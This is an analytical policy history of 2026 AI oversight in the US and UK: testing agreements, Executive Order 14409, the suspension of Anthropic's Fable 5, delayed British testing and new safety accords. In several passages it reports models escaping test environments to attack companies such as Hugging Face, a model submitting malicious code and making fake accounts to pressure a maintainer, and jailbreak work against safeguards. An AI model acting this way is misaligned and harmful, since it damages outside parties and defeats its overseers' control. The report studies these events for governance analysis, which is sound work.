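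The paper by Barkett and colleagues is conceptual. Its three well-documented cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations with the same problems avoid it. They concede that revised frameworks are as consistent with learning as with drift, and that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They suggest that revisions reflecting learning should follow new safety findings and refine or strengthen thresholds, while those reflecting drift should follow competitors' moves and contain more permissive language and firmer provisions for adjusting to rivals.

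The provisions about rivals suggest drift. Anthropic widened its exception concerning rivals in October 2024 and added competitors to the main text in 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed a comparison with competitors to inform its release decisions. The order of these changes is also consistent with companies imitating one another, though the provisions do not share distinctive wording. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 support both drift and a response to new evidence, because the ambiguous biology results were new safety information, while the rest of its case concerned rivals and politics.

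A company's framework can also drift through published revisions. In May 2025, days before it first released a model with Level 3 protections, Anthropic published a redline of version 2.2, which excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that its Level 3 security had to stop. The silent revision rate does not capture such a change. Testing for drift would require comparing the date and direction of each revision with rivals' launches and new safety findings, and Zhu's collection of dated versions now supplies half of that material.

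## Washington moves from voluntary tests to control over releases, 2026

In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable model, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for them.

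Anthropic had chosen the members itself, but the government soon wanted a say. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The White House then objected on national-security grounds to Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. By early May officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments would use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

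### The May agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Together with the renegotiated 2024 agreements, these gave it access to models from five developers. According to NIST, CAISI had by then done at least 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, which removed an old obstacle, officials' reluctance to put secrets on a company's server.

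People at leading AI companies told Axios that the labs were cooperating partly "to avoid more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). This is unusually direct evidence of government pressure, although the sources were anonymous. The talks may also have begun before Mythos caused alarm, since Britain's access agreements had taken well over a year to negotiate.

CAISI was in a weak position. It had lost its director, Collin Burns, in April. Later in May, the announcement of the new agreements disappeared from the government's website without explanation, according to a Reuters report republished by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

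### Executive Order 14409

President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI security on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former official told CyberScoop that earlier tests had involved a lot of "hand holding" by the companies, and that the government now felt ready to test models alone. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing *Politico*, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had opposed the draft, while OpenAI had supported it.

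Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a review of new models, which works as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's cyber capabilities.
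2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

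The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, although several news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before everyone else does, so the total delay could be longer than 30 days. The cut from the draft's 90 days was therefore a smaller concession than it looks.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. Developers also cannot work out for themselves whether a model is covered, because the threshold depends on secret tests. Under Biden's revoked order, they could calculate this from the computing power used in training. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the voluntary system will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part,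 the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

The last clause of section 3 seems to rule out compulsion. It provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3 but not under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* on 8 June that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Four days later the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict a model already on sale.

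### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

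Members of both parties objected. In a letter released on 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its findings help other researchers, and that its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid them. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on publication and the removal of Burns and his successor, Chris Fall, who was CAISI's director when it announced the May agreements.

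### Anthropic loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the day of Ramkumar's report. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which sent risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

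At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a government directive to block all foreign nationals from using both models, including those in the United States and those among its own employees. It could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The government had not published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so outside lawyers had to assess its legal basis from Anthropic's description.

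Anthropic gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The government was apparently acting on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

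According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' demonstration did not need Mythos-level ability. It is weaker evidence about the technique's risk, because a harmless result on an easy target does not show what the technique would get out of the model on a hard one. Anthropic maintains that the technique got the model to do only routine defensive work. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether it had found something worse.

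Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Department, to which it belongs, had found inadequate. CAISI might have settled the matter by publishing an assessment, but it was no longer allowed to do so.

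The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research.

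Earlier in the year the administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Hostility to Anthropic may have influenced the directive, but it does not fully explain the administration's policy, because officials soon asked to restrict a model from OpenAI, with which they were on better terms.

### OpenAI agrees to wait

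In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic lost its models.

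OpenAI complied on 26 June. It sent officials the names of customers and received the officials' feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the strongest version had not crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, that version found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI gave its uncertainty about such tests as one reason for releasing the model in phases. But it wrote that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyberdefenders.

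The government intervened in different ways for different models, and for Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber it seems only to have had early access.

| Model | What the government did | Form | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Opposed admitting about 70 more organisations | Objection | Not clear |
| Claude Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals three days after launch | Binding directive | Unavailable for 19 days |
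| Claude Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals three days after launch | Binding directive | Back after 14 days for some American organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a launch to approved partners only | Request | Public 13 days after the limited preview |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before release | Early access | No delay reported |

### A framework that only a few companies have seen

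In July testing itself proved dangerous. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. It later disclosed that they had targeted three more companies. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). These incidents happened before release, whereas the review in Executive Order 14409 covers how a finished model reaches its users.

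The framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies at the White House, and said they would not publish the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry that companies the officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the review. The officials also planned a public event to promote the framework.

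The review applies only to closed models, which developers run on their own systems, according to Axios' account of the meeting. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt, probably to help American developers such as Meta and Nvidia compete with China. The exemption is also practical, because officials cannot approve a list of users for a model that anyone can copy. But the case for testing before release is strongest for open models, because the developer cannot withdraw one after finding a flaw, whereas the Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market in an evening.

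Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and announced a lawsuit (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

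In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The deliberations exemption is hard to reconcile with the government's briefing of half a dozen large companies on the framework four days after the document's date, though officials may have described the text without handing it over.

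### Voluntary review or licensing?

The government insists that participation is voluntary. In July, CNBC's sources said that officials would now have to approve the lists of companies allowed to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable cyber models. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order created. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The wording of section 3 of the order supports the official's statement.

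Critics say the system amounts to licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School said that officials were using existing legal powers to build a "backdoor" licensing regime. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also calls the system de facto licensing, and notes that nobody outside it knows which models the framework covers, who has seen it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

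The critics' description fits Anthropic best. It could sell Fable 5 again only after the government agreed. The government's conditions apply to future models, and it can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks them. OpenAI could legally have refused the request it received, but it had just seen its main rival lose its two best models. Developers of open models face no such conditions or requests. Licensing systems also usually have published criteria and a way to appeal, and American developers had neither. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that the Fable 5 ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

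### Speed, China and clearer rules

Sacks made the main argument against the restrictions, writing that Trump had been right to try to win the race with China through innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Axios also reported two security evaluations in which Chinese models had caught up with the best American ones at cyber tasks. If attackers can download an equally good Chinese model, keeping an American one from defenders does more harm than good. In late July, Trump said that the government had to be careful both ways and should not restrict companies so much that America fell behind China.

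The restrictions in June each caused a delay of less than three weeks, a short time compared with the months it takes to develop a new model. The uncertainty was probably more harmful, since a company that does not know whether officials will object cannot promise its customers a release date. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". CAISI's assessments of Chinese models could have helped settle how close the race was, but the administration had stopped their publication.

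Many critics therefore wanted rules rather than an end to testing. Kevin Bankston, who had called for binding transparency requirements in 2025, told Axios that the ad hoc restrictions were "how you crash the U.S. AI market". Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wanted a predictable process set out in law, and complained that a voluntary review of only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued for a stronger CAISI, and pointed to UK AISI as the main office for frontier AI in the British government. Some people in the industry even wanted Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the secret system would be "far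 more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything Biden had done.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it did so through a transparent process set out in law and treated all frontier developers equally. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the first two. But the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to fix the flaws in some code, so it might well score high on ease of use. The draft doesn't yet show how to weigh these scores against each other, which officials would have needed to know on 12 June.

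### What pressure changed

The events of 2026 are the clearest evidence in this history that government pressure affected what developers did. OpenAI accepted a release process that it openly disliked, and Anthropic made new promises of access while it was negotiating to get its models back, so neither step is much evidence that the company believed in what it agreed to. For these two companies, pressure mostly changed who could use a model and when, because both had been giving unreleased models to CAISI since 2024, and Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview before any official told it to. Pressure probably did more to bring about the testing itself at Google, Microsoft and xAI.

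Secrecy makes it harder to develop a shared understanding of adequate testing. In 2025 campaigners could quote the Seoul commitments when they criticized Google. People who were not at the August briefing cannot quote the White House framework, so they have no public standard for judging a company that skips the review or passes it easily. The companies and officials who know the rules may still come to agree on what good testing requires, but outside experts will not be able to challenge their interpretation.

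There are good reasons to keep some of it secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that labs might game the benchmarks that regulation depends on, and detailed results could help attackers. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and the worst findings, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding which models need a review, how long it lasts and what happens if a model does badly.

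## American and British testers clash, and new accords follow, September–December 2026

When the Commerce Department let Anthropic sell its strongest models again at the end of June 2026, the company promised American officials earlier access to future ones. On 1 September it launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences. American organisations got the model for testing, but Britain's AISI did not. The institute had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before.

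Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the government to admit others at home and abroad. It approved users through two schemes, one for defensive security professionals and one for life scientists. The restriction to American organisations explains why foreign customers had to wait, but not why the British tests were missing, because AISI had never needed to be a customer to test a model.

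Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions in Washington explain the gap better than AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber tests that summer. AISI could evidently still examine a strong hacking model, because in the week of the Mythos 5.1 launch it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "critical" for cybersecurity. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models conditionally and could reimpose them, whereas OpenAI had only received requests. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

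### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in *Politico* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, had also helped stop CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

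Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to these launches and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had declined to submit in a month.

| Model | Launch (2026) | Testing by AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Helped to attack the safeguards before launch |
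| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of the launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly none before launch |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none before launch |

A senior official gave *Politico* two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI must have tested Fable 5 and Astra after the Americans had finished. Two governments can test a model one after the other in the weeks before a launch, but if that was already the policy, it is hard to see why the White House had to ask.

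The security reason follows the logic of the June executive order, which lets the government study a model before "trusted partners" receive it. It is a better reason to withhold a model from customers, who will use it on real software, than from an ally's testers, who use practice targets. But AISI's own tests in July had shown that a model can act outside its practice targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed, but an American official could have cited the incident as a reason to distrust foreign testing.

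*Politico* reported that Anthropic seemed to have agreed, but the company declined to comment. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that neither company objected and that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 after the request. But Jones reported the withholding 15 days before the request became public, so either officials had already asked in private or Anthropic held the model back without being told to.

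The British government responded mildly in public. After the Mythos 5.1 launch, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had not had access to the model. Britain had little to bargain with because the institute still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model. A private member's bill due before Parliament that month addressed a different issue, proposing to ban the development of superintelligent AI.

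### What the companies' compliance shows

Until the autumn of 2026, a company could please the British government by giving AISI a model without offending any other government. The White House request made British testing politically harder to continue, so it is the clearest test so far of whether the companies had internalized the practice. Both had worked with AISI since 2024, at times meeting weekly and giving it unusually deep access. On Koh's account, such repeated contact should have produced people and procedures inside each company that resist a sudden change, but any resistance stayed private.

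Compliance is nevertheless weak evidence of what the companies believed, because both depend on Washington. Suppose that a company that regards British testing as a duty would still comply with such a request 80% of the time, because officials can take its products off the market, and that a company with no sense of duty would comply 95% of the time. Someone who first thought the two kinds of company equally likely should, after seeing one comply, put the chance that it was the dutiful kind at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or 46%. If the company had refused, the chance would have risen to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. The numbers are invented, but whenever nearly every company would comply, a refusal is much stronger evidence than compliance about whether a company has internalized the duty.

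Anthropic had the most to lose. A ban had already made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and by late September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another ban a few weeks before the sale would have worried investors.

The companies could, however, have satisfied both governments. The White House had asked them to keep new models from AISI only until the American review was over, so a company that thought British testing essential could have postponed its launch until AISI had also tested its model. Both companies launched on 22 September instead. Officials had not ruled out a delay, so the decision to launch is better evidence of the companies' priorities than their compliance is. It is still not conclusive, because the American review had no published end date and a rival might have launched in the meantime.

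Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers, and both companies kept their agreements with CAISI. They gave up only a second government's test, which many people at these companies may have regarded as useful but optional. The episode is therefore evidence against the idea that developers had come to feel a duty to AISI in particular. It doesn't show whether they would have kept letting outsiders test their models if Washington had asked them to stop altogether.

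### The block ends

*The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Trump had earlier said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Reuters, whose account appeared in The Straits Times, got no immediate reply from the companies or Trump's representatives, and there was still no official explanation. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the reversal a big win for Britain but expects a fight, because the British government was preparing to press for tougher AI security and international regulation.

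Although sharing was permitted, none of these accounts shows whether AISI received OpenAI's and Anthropic's November models before their public release. On 23 October the institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack, and Anthropic did its own analysis. The two organisations were evidently still working on the same problem, but Mythos 5 dates from June, so the study is not evidence that early access had resumed.

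If the companies did go back to AISI quickly, that would be evidence that they acted from habit or conviction, since neither British nor American law required it. It would also fit a commercial motive, because AISI's experts find flaws that the companies would otherwise have to find themselves. The block lasted about six weeks at most, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reversal, and that is too short to tell whether British testing would have declined without American permission.

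### A "morally binding" accord

Five days after *Politico*'s report, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Some developers had been calling for the industry to slow down, and the summer's escapes from test environments had alarmed the public. Each company promised four layers of control:

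1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
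4. A committee of independent directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The design closely resembles how American listed companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. Lawyers and directors know that model well, which makes it an obvious one to borrow when nobody has agreed how to supervise AI. It also fills a gap in the companies' safety frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues scored them, seven of the twelve got zero for internal audit.

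Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump praised the developers' "self-policing" and argued that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although his own government's testers at CAISI had by then been doing so for two years. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, much as a Biden official in 2023 called the first White House pledge a bridge to regulation. Unlike Biden's government, which wanted that regulation, Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, though the accord leaves open the possibility of writing its terms into law.

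Reactions depended on what people wanted from government. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a path to self-regulation as "in many ways a positive step", though it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

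On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported on internal OpenAI emails from the months before its models hacked Hugging Face. Staff had raised concerns about security, and executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate checks. OpenAI's specialists apparently held the professional standards that DiMaggio and Powell describe, but their managers overrode them. The accord requires an internal team with direct access to independent directors, which might have made overriding them harder.

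### The duty to report, and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). Five days later the task force told developers to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and that incident prompted the instruction (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Gold calls the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

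The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Congress had passed no federal law for the task force to enforce, so the warning carried weight because of what the Commerce Department had done to Anthropic in June. California's SB 53, by contrast, sets a deadline and fines but defines an incident narrowly. A model that applies for visas by itself would probably fall outside SB 53 too, but plainly within the task force's instruction.

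The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The September accord had set no dates, but on 3 December the task force's leaders and the six companies agreed on some. Ashley Gold of Semafor reported the dates first, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

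| Deadline | What each company must do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team of its own staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

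Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. The meeting does so mainly by making missed commitments easier to spot. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas the September text set no deadlines.

Oddly, though, the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors will check need to exist. Each company writes its own standards, so six auditors could approve six quite different sets of controls. The companies had only 28 days to find auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Few people can assess a frontier model, and the European Union's code of practice excuses a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic already has six METR staff working inside the company, but the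 published deadlines do not specify whether this arrangement counts as hiring an auditor.

The companies and the task force had not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could therefore have a team, an auditor and a roadmap in place by New Year without knowing exactly what they should look for. Meyer and Rowan would expect a company mainly interested in appearances to manage this easily, but a serious company would also have to start by hiring people. The standards due in January will be much better evidence of how serious a company is than the appointments in December.

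### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security without waiting for Washington. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that a safety group complained the text was too weak.

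The complaint is fair as far as testing goes. The Seoul signatories had promised in 2024 to consider outsiders' results "as appropriate", and Google's conduct over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how loosely that promise could be interpreted. The alerts are more useful, because a warning that models have learned to escape a certain kind of test environment could prevent the same accident at another developer.

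The United States and China, both critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Canada and France have developers in Cohere and Mistral, but the most capable models come from American companies, and the September request had just shown that the White House could interrupt those companies' cooperation with a foreign tester. A promise of outside testing that OpenAI or Anthropic makes in Paris therefore holds only as long as the US government consents.

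### The new accords beside the old pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both 2026 accords, as well as the White House commitments and the Bletchley statement of 2023. Of the 2026 accords, Google and Meta signed only the one with Trump, and Microsoft signed only the one in Paris. Amazon, one of the original seven companies to make the White House commitments, was not among the six that signed with Trump.

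| | White House commitments, 2023 | Bletchley statement, 2023 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, later 16 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Who tests | Company staff and outside experts | Developers, with a growing role for governments | The company; an outside auditor checks its controls | Outsiders, "where appropriate" |
| When | For major releases within scope | Before and after release | During training and deployment | No deadlines |
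| How compliance shows | Published reports | Governments share results where safe | Reports to a board committee | Shared alerts about serious incidents |
| After a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No enforcement announced | No common limits to enforce |

In 2023 the companies promised that outsiders would attack their models. The Joint Commitment uses similar vocabulary, but it has outsiders examine a company's controls instead. If a company uses a filter to block questions about dangerous viruses, an auditor might confirm that the filter is running, that its alarms reach the right people and that they respond within an hour, and report that everything operates as intended. A red-teamer might get past the same filter in an afternoon by rewording the question. Good evaluators would do both jobs, and the accord allows a company to choose an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, but it doesn't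 require anyone to try to break the model.

The 2023 White House pledge tied red-teaming to public releases, so it did not cover a model that escaped during a test or did harm inside the company. The new accord's monitoring "during training and deployment" does cover such cases, including the summer's hacks, which some lawyers think European law does not reach. But none of the four layers sets a point before release by which a company must have finished testing and reviewed the results. A developer could comply with the accord by monitoring a model continuously and releasing it whenever it chose.

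Compliance has become harder for the public to judge. The White House pledge of 2023 committed companies to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures, so Wang and colleagues could score the signatories from public documents. The auditors of 2026 may learn far more than researchers can from such documents, but they report to company directors. Of the five tasks agreed in December, companies must announce only the roadmap.

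The four texts set out almost no consequences for a breach, so any will have to come from elsewhere. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-fraud law when its models hacked Hugging Face. The FTC, whose chairman helps to lead the task force, can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. It might treat a broken safety promise the same way, though it could equally have done so in 2023. The Commerce Department could take a model off the market overnight, as it did in June.

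King and Lenox concluded from studying the chemical industry that self-regulation needs outsiders who can both find out what a company is doing and punish it. The Joint Commitment separates these powers. The auditors will know what happens inside the companies but can at most resign or complain to the board. The officials who can punish a company have no right under the four layers to see what the auditors find.
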